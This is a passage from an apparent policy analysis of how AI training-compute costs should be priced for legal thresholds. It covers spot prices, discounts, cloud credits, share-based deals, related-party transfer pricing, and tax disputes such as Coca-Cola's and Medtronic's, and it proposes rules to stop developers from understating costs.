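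A price from a single day is the most current but the easiest to exploit. Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. If a rent of $4.00 fell by that much overnight, the example run would cost $172.8 million if it began the day before the cut and $96.8 million if it began the day after. A developer that also sells cloud computing could make such a cut itself. Indices can also disagree about the price on a given day. In spring 2026 one H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous online guide.

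Using a 12-month average price would leave almost nothing to gain from a one-day price cut. If the regulator fixed the price each January, developers would also know it before they planned a run. The fixed price can be badly out of date by December, but that is probably acceptable for a threshold, because the $100 million figure is only a rough guide to which companies can afford the duties, and not knowing whether the law applies is a more immediate problem for a developer.

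Neither state defined the "start" of training. If the developer in the example ran its job for ten days in January 2026, paused, and ran the remaining 80 days starting in March, its cost could be calculated in three ways. Pricing everything at the January rate gives $76.7 million, pricing each part at the rate when it began gives $98.8 million, and pricing everything at the March rate gives $101.5 million. Under the first rule, a developer that expected prices to rise could start a small job early to secure the lower rate.

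Pricing each chip-hour at the rate in force when the developer used it would remove that incentive. If the rate were fixed each January, only a run that continued into a new year would need two prices. SB 1047 partly addressed the problem by pricing the fine-tuning of a covered model separately, at the rate when the fine-tuning began.

### What a developer could reasonably assess

Both laws required only that the price be "reasonably assessed" by the developer. For a run starting in October 2025, a developer could have used SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price of $1.70 and reported $73.4 million, or the composite of $2.84 and reported $122.7 million. Both choices seem reasonable, since the contract price is closer to what large customers pay and the composite covers more of the market. A regulator that preferred the composite would have to show that the contract price was unreasonable, which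 is much harder than showing that the composite was better.

The higher defensible price is 67% above the lower, and the developer can choose between them. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for developers close to the threshold, who could leave a modest buffer or comply. That would be a good answer if the prices differed by only 5% or 10%.

A published rate table would remove most of that choice. SB 1047 instructed a state agency to update the operations figure every year but did not assign anyone to publish a price. The same agency could have published an hourly price for each common chip, based on the product named in the law, and a rule for comparing chips that nobody rents. At a listed price of $3.00, the $100 million threshold becomes 33.3 million chip-hours, which a developer can check against its scheduler records without an economic analysis.

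The agency would need better data than the public indices have. It could require cloud companies to report their contract prices in confidence and publish only the averages. Several of those companies also train large models, so they would have a reason to understate their prices, but misreporting a signed contract is riskier than lowering a posted price. The agency would also need a way to add chips to the table during the year. Otherwise a developer could train on a new chip before the agency had priced it, and go back to making its own estimate of the price.

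## Discounts, cloud credits and computing paid for with shares

A rate table would ignore what the developer paid. Under a law that counts real payments, as the FRONTIER Act would, the cost of the same 43.2 million chip-hours depends on the terms of the deal. Large developers often pay partly with promises, shares or a portion of future sales.

| How the developer pays for the example run | Cash paid during the run | Market-price cost |
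|---|---|---|
| Cash at market rent | $129.6 million | $129.6 million |
| Cash after a 40% discount | $77.8 million | $129.6 million |
| $1.00 per chip-hour plus a share of the model's revenue | $43.2 million | $129.6 million |
| Free cloud credits, or credits received for shares | $0 | $129.6 million |
| A note that the developer repays years later | $0 | $129.6 million |

A cloud credit is a prepaid or donated right to use a cloud provider's services.

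Much of the public evidence on these deals comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used internal documents that the companies had to hand over, and redacted many passages to protect trade secrets. Newer terms come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before listing its shares. Anthropic's non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners", several of which also sell it computing.

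### Volume discounts

A 40% discount is not unusual. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI machines to customers that committed to three years. The FTC staff found that some partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but the staff did not study the discounts that other large customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the partners got special treatment.

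In the example, the developer pays the provider $77.8 million, which is $51.8 million less than market rent. Both companies record $77.8 million in their accounts, so an auditor can find the discount only in the contract. Public copies of contracts may omit the prices needed to calculate it. For example, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic withheld the prices per pod of chips from the contracts it filed, as securities rules allow.

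A developer could fairly object that a bulk discount is a real saving, since a large, long contract spares the provider the cost of finding other customers and the risk of idle chips. If anyone can rent 20,000 chips for a year at $1.80 an hour, then $1.80 is the market price for that quantity and $3.00 overstates the cost. Regulators should therefore base the official rate on large contracts, so that it already includes the usual bulk discount, and disregard only the part of any discount beyond that.

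That extra part may not be a saving, because the developer can pay for it in other ways. FTC staff found that providers received access to their partners' models and research, and feedback on the design of their own AI chips. If a provider cuts the rent by $20 million in return for design help worth $20 million, the computing costs the developer as much as before.

A developer can also have to buy more computing than it uses to get a discount. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Suppose the developer in the example commits to 60 million chip-hours to get its $1.80 price, and has no use for the 16.8 million left over after the run. It pays $108 million, or $2.50 for each hour it used. A regulator that accepts the discounted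 price should also count the hours left over from the run, unless the developer used them for something else.

Prices can also vary over the life of a contract. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity online. That reduction has an obvious commercial reason, but a provider could also charge $1.00 an hour for the first three months of a one-year contract and about $3.67 for the other nine. The average would still be $3.00, but the invoices for a run in the first three months would total only $43.2 million. Pricing the run at the contract's average rate would solve this.

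A developer with several suppliers can choose which contract to assign to a run. Anthropic manages its computing "as a single, fungible pool", according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). If half of a pool of similar chips costs $1.80 an hour and the other half $3.00, the example run costs $77.8 million at the lower price and $103.7 million at the average price. The average is fairer, since the developer could have assigned the cheaper chips to any of its work.

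### Free credits

Cloud providers give credits to start-ups in the hope that they will become paying customers. If credits cover the whole example run, the developer pays nothing. The provider loses up to $129.6 million in revenue if it could have rented the chips to someone else, but little more than the $8.6 million for power and upkeep if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

The provider normally records no revenue for a free trial of this kind, and the developer records no expense. A nonprofit that receives the same computing as a donation generally has to record it at fair value, which is roughly what it would have cost to buy. Two developers could therefore run the same job on free chips, with one reporting a cost of zero and the other about $129.6 million.

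Counting credits at face value would also be unreliable. If the provider's list price is $5.00 per chip-hour, the run uses up $216 million of credits, even though the market rent is $129.6 million. An auditor should count the chip-hours the credits bought and apply the official rate to those.

### Investments that return as purchases

A developer that gives shares for cloud credits is paying for them. The FTC staff concluded that the cloud companies were, to a significant extent, investing by supplying computing. The staff called this "circular spending" because the developers had to spend a large portion of each investment on the investor's cloud. By January 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it promised in return for the second half of the investment. Google had reportedly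 invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud.

Suppose a provider buys $130 million of the example developer's shares for cash, and the developer spends $129.6 million of it on the run. The provider records an investment and $129.6 million of revenue, and the developer records new share capital and a $129.6 million expense. If the provider instead exchanges cloud credits for the shares, it supplies the same chip-hours and receives the same stake, but the developer pays no cash. A rule that counted only cash would therefore put the run's cost at $129.6 million under the first deal and zero under the second.

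The price of the shares can also hide part of the price of the computing. If the provider charges only $1.80 an hour but buys the developer's shares for $51.8 million less than they are worth, the developer has still paid the full $129.6 million. The FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies considered the investments and cloud commitments linked, and one had put a large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnership. At least one cloud company, however, said publicly that a separate team had made the investment decision. A cost rule could treat linked contracts as one, as US accounting rules already require a seller to do if it negotiated them with the same customer as a package, at about the same time.

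Anthropic's commitments have since grown far beyond the investments.

| Supplier | Recent investment in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5.0 billion, with up to $15 billion more | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | $10.0 billion, with up to $20 billion more | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion by May 2033 |

Most of these terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the filing. The Google minimum is a later figure from Sean, and information on the Microsoft investment comes from Rijo. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity.

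The filing differs from earlier press reports. In April, Axios's *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) put Amazon's optional further investment at up to $20 billion. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, though Zinner notes that the report may have covered different agreements. A regulator should work from the contracts, because dividing a reported total by a guessed number of chips could give almost any hourly price.

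Suppliers can also take payment by deducting it from what they owe the developer. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic and can choose to recover them by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts. A computing bill could be settled the same way. If the example developer owes $129.6 million for chips and the provider owes it $60 million for using its models, the developer might transfer only $69.6 million, but the run still costs $129.6 million.

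Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, as rent for chips it leases to Anthropic. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't draw the money as cash and that Broadcom normally adds interest to the debt every quarter, at 9% a year. On those terms, a developer that paid for the example run with a note would owe about $185 million after four years. A cost rule should count the $129.6 million in rent when it falls due. It should exclude the interest, which is the price of paying later, because a developer that borrowed the same sum from a bank would not count the interest as a training cost.

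### Shares and warrants

A supplier can give a discount in its own shares. The chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, in return for large chip orders. AMD recorded a non-cash cost of $1,097 million for these warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as it began shipping its new MI450 chips (*The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion*, International Business Times, 2026). If the two companies use all their warrants, they could together own about a sixth of AMD, according to Colliander (*AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, 2026).

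Under US accounting rules, a seller generally deducts the value of such warrants from its revenue, and a buyer that receives them deducts their value from the purchase price. If the example developer bought its $1 billion cluster and received warrants worth $200 million, it would record the hardware at $800 million. The run's cost under the four-year ownership method would fall from $70.3 million to $58.0 million. If the warrants then tripled in value and the developer deducted the new value, the cost would fall to $33.3 million. A training-cost rule should ignore the warrants and start from the full $1 billion, because the supplier's share price is unrelated to the size of the run.

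A developer can also pay for computing with its own shares. Under US accounting rules, the developer records the computing at the value of the shares on the date it grants them. The provider records as revenue the value of the shares at the start of the contract. If it can't reasonably estimate that value, it uses the normal selling price of the computing instead. Under international accounting rules, the developer usually records the value of the computing it receives. A regulator should also use that value, since computing is easier to price than shares in a private company.

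The two sides of a deal can disagree widely about such values. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how Amazon and Anthropic valued the same convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, on September 30, 2026. Amazon recorded $146.2 billion and Anthropic $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because a borrower takes its own credit risk into account, but Amazon's figure was 12% higher. If the example developer paid for its run with shares it valued at $90 million, a provider that valued them 12% higher would record about $101 million, putting the two figures on opposite sides of a $100 million threshold.

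The valuation date matters even more. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion in an April 2026 filing, according to Fortune (2026), less than a third of the September figure. As the notes rose in value, Anthropic had to record a charge of $94.3 billion over nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the company's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year to this revaluation, and notes that its cash flow was positive. None of the charge was spending on computing, so a regulator could not treat the total expenses on an income statement as the cost of developing AI.

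Comparing the books of both companies in a deal would be a useful check, but public filings rarely allow it. Cape Fear Advisors identified 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named only four of them. Its undated companion piece, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, adds that the largest computing deals appear in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. A regulator would need the power to ask both companies for the contract.

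### Revenue sharing

A provider can charge little for computing and take a share of the developer's sales instead. The FTC staff found revenue sharing in more than one of the three partnerships, and press reports had described it in all of them. According to those reports, the provider's share can include sales the developer makes directly to its own customers.

If the developer in the example pays $1.00 per chip-hour plus 10% of the model's revenue, its final cost depends on how well the model sells:

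| Revenue from the model | Chip rent | Provider's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $43.2 million | $20 million | $63.2 million |
| $1 billion | $43.2 million | $100 million | $143.2 million |

Nobody knows the total when the run ends. The developer will probably record the 10% as a cost of sales in later years, so the training cost in its books stays at $43.2 million.

Some revenue sharing is a payment for finding customers. Anthropic pays commissions to cloud companies that sell its Claude models through their platforms, and Rijo reports that these apply to nearly half of its sales. Such commissions shouldn't count as a training cost. An unusually high commission alongside an unusually low computing price could mean that part of the commission is really payment for computing, but an auditor would have to guess how much. The market-price method makes that guess unnecessary.

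### Why the rules for contractors have to be reversed

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor that receives a rebate or credit on a cost it has charged to the government must pass on the government's share, either by reducing the cost or by paying a refund. A defense contractor that rented the example's chips for $129.6 million and later received a $51.8 million rebate could charge only $77.8 million.

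The rule suits contractors because they gain by overstating their costs, but a developer near a threshold gains by understating them. If an AI law copied the rule, a provider could rebate enough of the rent to bring the run's cost below $100 million, and the regulator would have to accept the lower figure. Several other rules for contractors have the same problem.

| Rule for contractors | Version for a cost threshold |
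|---|---|
| Rebates and credits reduce the cost | Rebates and credits leave the cost unchanged |
| A cost can be no higher than a prudent buyer would pay | A cost can be no lower than the normal market price |
| The contractor needs records to include a cost | The developer needs records to exclude a cost |
| Equipment lives can be no shorter than past records support (mostly repealed in 2026) | Equipment lives can be no longer than past records support |
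| Rent after a sale and leaseback has a maximum | Rent after a sale and leaseback has a minimum |

Rules on consistency, such as Standard 402, work in both directions and don't need to be reversed.

The reversed rule on credits should exempt refunds for computing that the developer never received. If an outage stops all 20,000 chips for five days and the provider refunds $7.2 million, the developer should be able to deduct the refund, as long as the regulator also removes those hours from the count.

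### Donated computing under the FRONTIER Act

A developer that trains on donated chips neither pays nor owes anything for them, so on a plain reading of "amounts paid or incurred", its expenditure on them is zero, even if its accounts show the donation at fair value. The donor's own costs would count only if the donor were an affiliate of the developer.

Credits received for shares are harder to exclude. If a contract exchanges $100 million of shares for $100 million of credits, a regulator could argue that the developer has paid $100 million in shares instead of cash. The developer could reply that issuing shares costs the company nothing and only dilutes its owners. The regulator seems to have the better case, because the two companies agreed on a price, but the US House of Representatives bill doesn't settle the question.

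Minimum commitments could instead make a developer's total too high. If a developer "incurred" its whole commitment on the day it signed, Anthropic would have added $276.2 billion to its total before receiving most of the computing. The more sensible reading of "incurred" is that each part counts when the supplier delivers it, or when a payment for unused capacity falls due.

An ordinary discount could keep a company out of the bill's tiers altogether. A developer that rents 20,000 chips at $3.00 an hour reaches the $1 billion figure in about 23 months. With a 40% discount, it spends $315.4 million a year, or $946 million over the full 36 months, so it never becomes a large frontier developer if it has no other development spending.

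Congress could close most of these gaps by requiring developers to count computing at an official rate whenever they paid less than that rate in cash. The bill's revenue test would still protect a small nonprofit that trained on donated chips.

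## Computing bought from a related company

A law that counts real spending has to deal with suppliers that share an owner with the developer. Suppose a sister company owns the 20,000 chips in the example and charges the developer $0.20 per chip-hour, just enough to cover power and upkeep. The run then costs the developer $8.6 million, although the group has used the same hardware for the same 90 days. The sister company makes a large loss, but the owners don't mind because they own both companies.

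### Where a group can put the cost

| Structure | Example | What the developer could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud division that serves its own AI laboratory | Google | idle chips, networks and staff that the company assigns to the cloud division |
| A merged group | SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026 | chips, technicians and debt in another subsidiary |
| A special-purpose company that only owns chips and leases them out | the buyer in a sale and leaseback | promises the developer made to the chip owner |
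| A joint venture | a data center company with two parents | money the developer puts in as an owner instead of as a customer |
| A foreign subsidiary | a chip owner in Ireland | spending outside the reach of the law |

A laboratory that is a division of a larger company may get no invoice for the computing it uses, because it isn't a separate company. If the law measures the whole company, the only difficulty is dividing shared costs between training models and serving customers. If the laboratory is a subsidiary with its own accounts, the parent can charge it almost any price. A merged group can do the same, and has more subsidiaries to choose from. But SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic, so a regulator would have at least one outside price to compare with whatever xAI pays.

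A special-purpose company can postpone part of the cost. Suppose one buys the example's $1 billion cluster and leases it to the developer for four years at $1.00 per chip-hour, while the developer pays for power and upkeep. The rent comes to about $700 million. The developer covers the rest with a guarantee to pay the difference if the chips are worth less than $300 million at the end of the lease. The developer reports the run at $51.8 million. If the chips are worthless by then, the run's share of the guarantee is another $18.5 million, which brings the cost back to $70.3 million before interest. If outside investors own the special-purpose company, it might not count as a related party.

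In a joint venture, the developer can pay for part of its computing by investing in the venture. If it invests $60.5 million and in return gets chips at $1.60 an hour instead of $3.00, its rent for the run is $69.1 million, and it records the $60.5 million as an investment. The venture could also do the training itself. If each parent owns half and neither controls it, the venture might be a developer with no revenue and no affiliates, which would put it outside both tiers of the FRONTIER Act.

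That bill's phrase "in interstate or foreign commerce" may not cover everything a foreign subsidiary spends. It clearly covers rent that an American developer pays to its Irish subsidiary, but less clearly covers what the subsidiary pays an Irish utility for electricity or its own engineers in Dublin. A rule based on market prices would count the Irish chip-hours like any others.

Adding up the whole group's spending makes internal prices irrelevant only if the total excludes payments within the group. The FRONTIER Act adds a developer's spending to that of its affiliates but doesn't mention such payments. If a chip company spends $700 million on hardware and charges its sister developer $400 million to use it, the total could come to $1.1 billion, although the group has spent only $700 million. Likewise, a developer with no customers could exceed the $50 million revenue threshold because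 its sister company had earned $60 million in rent from it. Companies already remove internal payments from their consolidated accounts, so the bill could require the same here.

### Who counts as an affiliate

The total also depends on which companies belong to the group. US laws and proposals define that in quite different ways:

| Text | What makes two companies related | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
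| California's SB 53 | control, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries" | none |
| FRONTIER Act | control "through an intermediary" | none |
| Dean Ball's draft statute | direct or indirect control | 25% of votes, or other signs of control |
| US tax law on related companies | control of any kind, whether or not a contract provides for it | none |
| US anti-dumping law | ability to restrain or direct the other company, or a shareholding | 5% of voting shares |

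The SB 53 wording comes from the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. It is close to a standard phrase in US securities rules, "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's wording probably began as the same phrase and lost the first half, so it doesn't cover direct control.

The loss matters most in the simplest kind of group, where a parent directly owns both a developer and a chip company. Suppose the developer has $2 billion of revenue and has spent $400 million on AI development over 36 months, mostly on rent to the chip company, which has spent $3 billion on hardware. Read literally, the US House of Representatives text does not make the three companies affiliates, so the developer's total is $400 million, well short of the $1 billion figure for a large frontier developer. If the parent held the chip company through a shell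 company, the definition would apply and the total would exceed $3 billion. A group could therefore escape the law by simplifying its structure. A court might correct the slip, but a company facing heavy penalties could argue that it was entitled to rely on the literal wording.

Ball (2025), a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI, was more specific in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. The draft defines control as at least 25% of the voting interests, the right to appoint a majority of the board, or any other "controlling influence". Its spending test is also $1 billion over 36 months, but the test adds in only "affiliates under common control", which could mean sister companies and not the developer's parent or subsidiaries. It also counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, so a cloud affiliate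 that used 40% of its chips for training might leave out the cost of all its chips.

Large minority investors are the hardest case. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after the developer reorganized in October 2025. Under Ball's draft, that stake would count as control if it carried the same proportion of votes. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, a regulator would have to prove control from the facts. A voting test would also miss a cloud company that owned far more than 25% of a developer but held only non-voting shares. Meta, the tenant of the Hyperion data center in Louisiana, holds only 20% of the joint venture it formed with Blue Owl funds to own the site.

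US banking law is more careful. Its three basic tests of control are much the same as Ball's, but since 2020 the Federal Reserve has also considered business between an investor and the company it has invested in. It presumes that an investor with at least 15% of a class of voting shares has control if their dealings reach 2% of that company's annual revenue or expenses. A cloud company that supplied most of a developer's computing would easily meet the 2% threshold.

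But if every such investor counted as an affiliate, a small start-up could be regulated as a very large frontier developer. A start-up with $40 million of revenue is below both tiers of the FRONTIER Act, but if a large cloud company with a 26% stake were its affiliate, that company's revenue and spending would be added to its own. It would make more sense to use two tests. A law could combine companies' totals only where one actually controls the other, and use a much lower threshold, such as 5% of all shares, to decide when to distrust the price one charges the other.

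### Pricing a chip-hour at arm's length

Transfer pricing covers both how related companies set the prices they charge each other and how tax authorities review those prices. In the United States, section 482 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the IRS move income between companies under common control. The standard is the arm's-length price, and the regulations offer several methods of finding it. The company and the IRS are each supposed to use whichever method gives the most reliable answer in the particular case.

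Suppose a sister company owns the example's chips, which cost $1.63 per chip-hour over a four-year life, including power and upkeep. The four main methods could give these results:

| Method | Assumption | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable prices | outsiders pay $3.00, less 15% for a large order | $2.55 | $110.2 million |
| Cost plus a markup | 8% markup | $1.76 | $75.9 million |
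| Comparable profits | similar companies earn 12% a year on their assets | $2.31 | $99.9 million |
| Profit split | the chip owner gets 20% of the combined profit | $3.15 | $136.2 million |

The most direct evidence is a comparable price, ideally from a contract in which the same seller rents the same chips to an unrelated customer. An accountant adjusts that price for differences such as the length of the contract, the number of chips and the network. The 15% in the table is one such adjustment, and whether it is set at 15% or 25% would determine whether the run cost more than $100 million.

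Cost plus starts from the supplier's own cost and adds the markup that independent suppliers earn on similar work. The result therefore depends on how the supplier accounts for its hardware. With a three-year life, the same 8% markup gives $98.1 million, and with a capital charge of 4.75% on top of the four-year cost, it gives $88.6 million. The developer would also have to justify the 8%, which might suit a contractor that looks after someone else's machines but not a company that bought its own. On a cluster that runs all year, an 8% markup earns the chip owner about $22.8 million, or 2.3% of the $1 billion it paid. That is less than half the Treasury's 4.75% rate, so an unrelated company would have earned more by lending to the government.

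The comparable profits method is based on the supplier's overall profit instead of its prices. If independent chip-rental companies earn 12% a year on their assets, a $1 billion cluster should earn about $29.6 million in 90 days. Adding that to the $70.3 million cost gives $99.9 million. At 13%, the total would be $102.3 million.

A profit split divides the related companies' combined profit according to what each contributes. Suppose the finished model is expected to bring in $400 million after every cost except training computing. Subtracting the $70.3 million cost of the chips leaves a combined profit of $329.7 million. If the chip owner's contribution entitles it to 20% of that profit, the run costs $136.2 million, or $3.15 per chip-hour. If the share is 5%, the run costs $86.8 million. The method can make sense when both companies contribute something unique, such as a chip design and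 a training method that depend on each other. But it is a poor choice for a threshold, because the measured cost of the same run would be higher if the model were expected to sell better.

US tax rules also accept a range of results, usually the middle half of those from comparable companies. If the middle half of independent chip owners earned between 8% and 18% on their assets, any cost from $90.0 million to $114.7 million would be at arm's length. The IRS normally makes an adjustment only when a company's result is outside the range, and then moves the result to the median. A developer near a threshold would therefore choose $90.0 million, so a safety regulator that borrowed these methods should use the median for every developer.

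Tax returns can still help a regulator detect a price that is too low. A group with its laboratory in the United States and its chips in a low-tax country has a reason to charge the laboratory a high rent, since that moves profit abroad. If the group told the IRS that the arm's-length price was $3.00, it would struggle to justify a price of $1.76 to a safety regulator. The check works less well when the chip owner is in the higher-tax country, because a low rent would then reduce both the group's taxes and the reported cost of the training run.

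### Coca-Cola and its bottlers

Even with detailed rules, disputes over these methods can last for decades. Coca-Cola licenses foreign plants, mostly its own subsidiaries, to make the concentrate that bottlers turn into drinks. The plants must pay the American parent for its brands and formulas. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *The Coca-Cola Company & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2020), the company and the IRS agreed on a formula in 1996 to settle a dispute over 1987 to 1995. Each plant kept a profit equal to 10% of its gross sales and split the remaining profit equally with the parent. Coca-Cola kept using this "10-50-50" formula afterwards.

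For 2007 to 2009, the IRS switched to the comparable profits method. It calculated the average return that independent Coca-Cola bottlers earned on their operating assets, applied that rate to each plant's assets, and treated all profit above that return as the parent's. This raised the parent's taxable income by more than $9 billion. Plants in Ireland and Brazil accounted for about 85% of the disputed adjustments.

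Coca-Cola objected that the bottlers were not comparable because its plants owned valuable "marketing intangibles", which they had created by paying for advertising in their own markets. Those assets were not on the plants' balance sheets or in any contract. In November 2020 the Tax Court upheld the IRS's method but let the company subtract about $1.8 billion of dividends that the plants had paid in place of royalties. *Coke Concentrate*, an analysis by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, called the decision the biggest IRS win in decades. In earlier cases, the court had repeatedly rejected the comparable profits method in favor of comparable prices.

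The Tax Court ruled for the IRS again in November 2023, on a remaining issue about the Brazilian plant, and in August 2024 it set the additional tax at $2.7 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Coca-Cola paid about $6 billion, including interest, and appealed. If it loses, it could owe a further $14 billion for later years. Its accountants and the IRS were applying the same legal standard to the same plants. But the company had reserved only $493 million for the dispute, while putting its maximum exposure at about $18 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?*

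The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit heard the case on June 25, 2026. Much of the argument was about whether the IRS should have warned Coca-Cola before dropping the old formula, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*. The company's lawyer said the IRS still applied the formula to 11 of Coca-Cola's 18 foreign plants. The government replied that each tax year is judged separately, and that the 1996 agreement promised relief from penalties in later years but not from the tax. The court had not published a ruling by early December.

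### Medtronic's search for a comparable license

Medtronic, a medical device maker, has been in court over its 2005 and 2006 taxes without a final ruling. Its Puerto Rican subsidiary made devices using the American parent's technology and paid a royalty for it. The IRS thought the royalty was far too low and claimed another $548 million in tax for 2005 and $810 million for 2006, according to KPMG's *Eighth Circuit* (2025).

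| Stage | Method | Share of profit for the subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| IRS position | comparable profits | 12–14% |
| Tax Court, 2016 | comparable price, from a license with an outside company | 46% |
| Court of Appeals, 2018 | rejected the 2016 decision for lack of findings | undecided |
| Tax Court, 2022 | a mixture of both sides' methods | 31% |
| Court of Appeals, 2025 | rejected the mixture | undecided |

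The percentages are from Miller & Chevalier's *Eighth Circuit Remands Medtronic Transfer Pricing Case (Again)*. Under the 2016 decision, Medtronic owed $26.7 million more for 2005 and had overpaid $12.4 million for 2006. The net amount was about 1% of the IRS's claim.

Most of the argument was about Medtronic's use of a license agreement with an unrelated company, Pacesetter, as a comparison. That agreement covered only patents, while Medtronic's subsidiary also received know-how, trade secrets and regulatory approvals. Pacesetter's products earned an average margin of 29%, against 54% for Medtronic's, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Eighth Circuit Again Remands Medtronic Transfer Pricing Dispute*. In 2022 the Tax Court decided that the agreement was not comparable after all, but still used it as the starting point for its mixed method. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth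 Circuit held in September 2025 that the Tax Court could not use the agreement this way.

The appeals court also found that the Tax Court had been too strict about the IRS's comparison companies. They only had to be "sufficiently similar" to the subsidiary, with adjustments for differences that affected profit, and did not have to make the same products. The appeals court sent the case back for findings on the companies' assets, on who bore the risk of lawsuits over faulty devices, and on how much time and money Medtronic would have needed to manufacture somewhere else. By March 2026 the two sides were exploring a settlement to avoid a third trial, according to Moses (2026), in *Medtronic, IRS Pursuing Settlement In Transfer Pricing Case*.

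### Deciding within months

A safety regulator could not wait two decades, because the model would be obsolete by then. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer as little as 90 days after it first qualified as a large frontier developer to publish a risk framework and hire an auditor. Ball's draft has a slower timetable, with the framework due 120 days after the developer's audited accounts first show that it has passed the spending threshold. Audited accounts give the regulator better figures, but a company could pass the threshold in January and have no audited accounts for the year until the following spring.

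Computing should be easier to price than brands and medical patents, because a chip-hour is a fairly standard product with many outside buyers, while nobody sells a close substitute for the Coca-Cola trademark. Disputes are most likely to resemble Medtronic's when the chips are designed in-house, or when the affiliate also supplies software and engineers that the developer could not get elsewhere.

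Both cases suggest that the law should name one method in advance, with a default price, instead of asking a court to find the best method afterwards. The judges in Medtronic's case moved the subsidiary's share from 46% to 31%, although the facts of 2005 had not changed. The regulator should also set an end date for any method it accepts. Coca-Cola's main complaint is that the IRS left a formula alone through years of audits and then abandoned it for years that were already over.

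A developer should also have to comply while it disputes the result. Coca-Cola paid $6 billion in 2024 to stop interest from growing, and will get the money back if it wins. A developer that published a safety plan and later won its case could not recover the cost of writing it, but that cost would be small compared with the cost of training a large model. If the developer could wait to comply, the model would be unregulated until the dispute ended.

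Even a final ruling may not settle the value. In 2025, the Tax Court valued Facebook's technology in the dispute over shared development costs. Facebook's parent, Meta, is now fighting a tax bill of nearly $16 billion, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*. Meta argues that the IRS wants a "do-over" by valuing the same technology under a different method.

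### Transfers at cost in defense contracts

US defense contracting uses a simpler rule. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-26 Material costs*, a contractor that gets supplies or services from a company under common control can normally charge the government only what they cost that company. This stops a group from adding a profit at every step. Under this rule, the example run would cost $70.3 million with a four-year hardware life, or $82.0 million with the capital charge, regardless of the sister company's price.

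The contractor can charge a price instead if three conditions hold. The supplier must have an established practice of charging a price other than cost for the group's commercial work. The item must qualify for an exemption from the detailed cost data the government otherwise demands, for instance because it is a commercial product. The contracting officer must not have found the price unreasonable. If the price comes from a catalog or the market, the contractor should adjust it for the quantity it is buying.

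A large cloud company might meet all three conditions, so the rule could put the cost of the same run at either $82.0 million or close to market rent. Contractors and auditors have sometimes struggled to tell which basis applies, according to Mondaq's *Risky business intracompany transfers at price v cost*. The regulation also does not define "common control", as Redstone GCI's *Intercompany transaction cost restrictions and allowability for government contractors* notes, though people generally presume it exists when one parent owns both companies.

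Under a separate rule for rent, a contractor that leases property from a company under common control can charge no more than the normal cost of owning it, including depreciation, taxes, insurance, maintenance and the capital charge. If the related company regularly leases similar property to outsiders, the government instead judges the rent by what is reasonable in the market. For the example run, a special-purpose company that owns the chips and rents them only to one related customer could charge at most $82.0 million. If it also regularly rented similar chips to outsiders, it could charge up to about $129.6 million.

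These limits would not work very well even if a rule on training costs turned them into minimums. If the sister company charged $1.00 per chip-hour, the rule would raise the run's cost from $43.2 million to $82.0 million, which is still below the threshold. The rule would also bring back every argument about how long chips last.

### The highest of three prices

Anti-dumping law deals with companies that want their costs to look low. The United States can put extra duties on imports that foreign producers sell below fair value, and the Department of Commerce often determines fair value by working out what the goods cost to make. A steel producer that buys iron ore from its own mining company has a reason to report a low price for the ore, because a lower production cost makes it easier to show that the steel is not underpriced.

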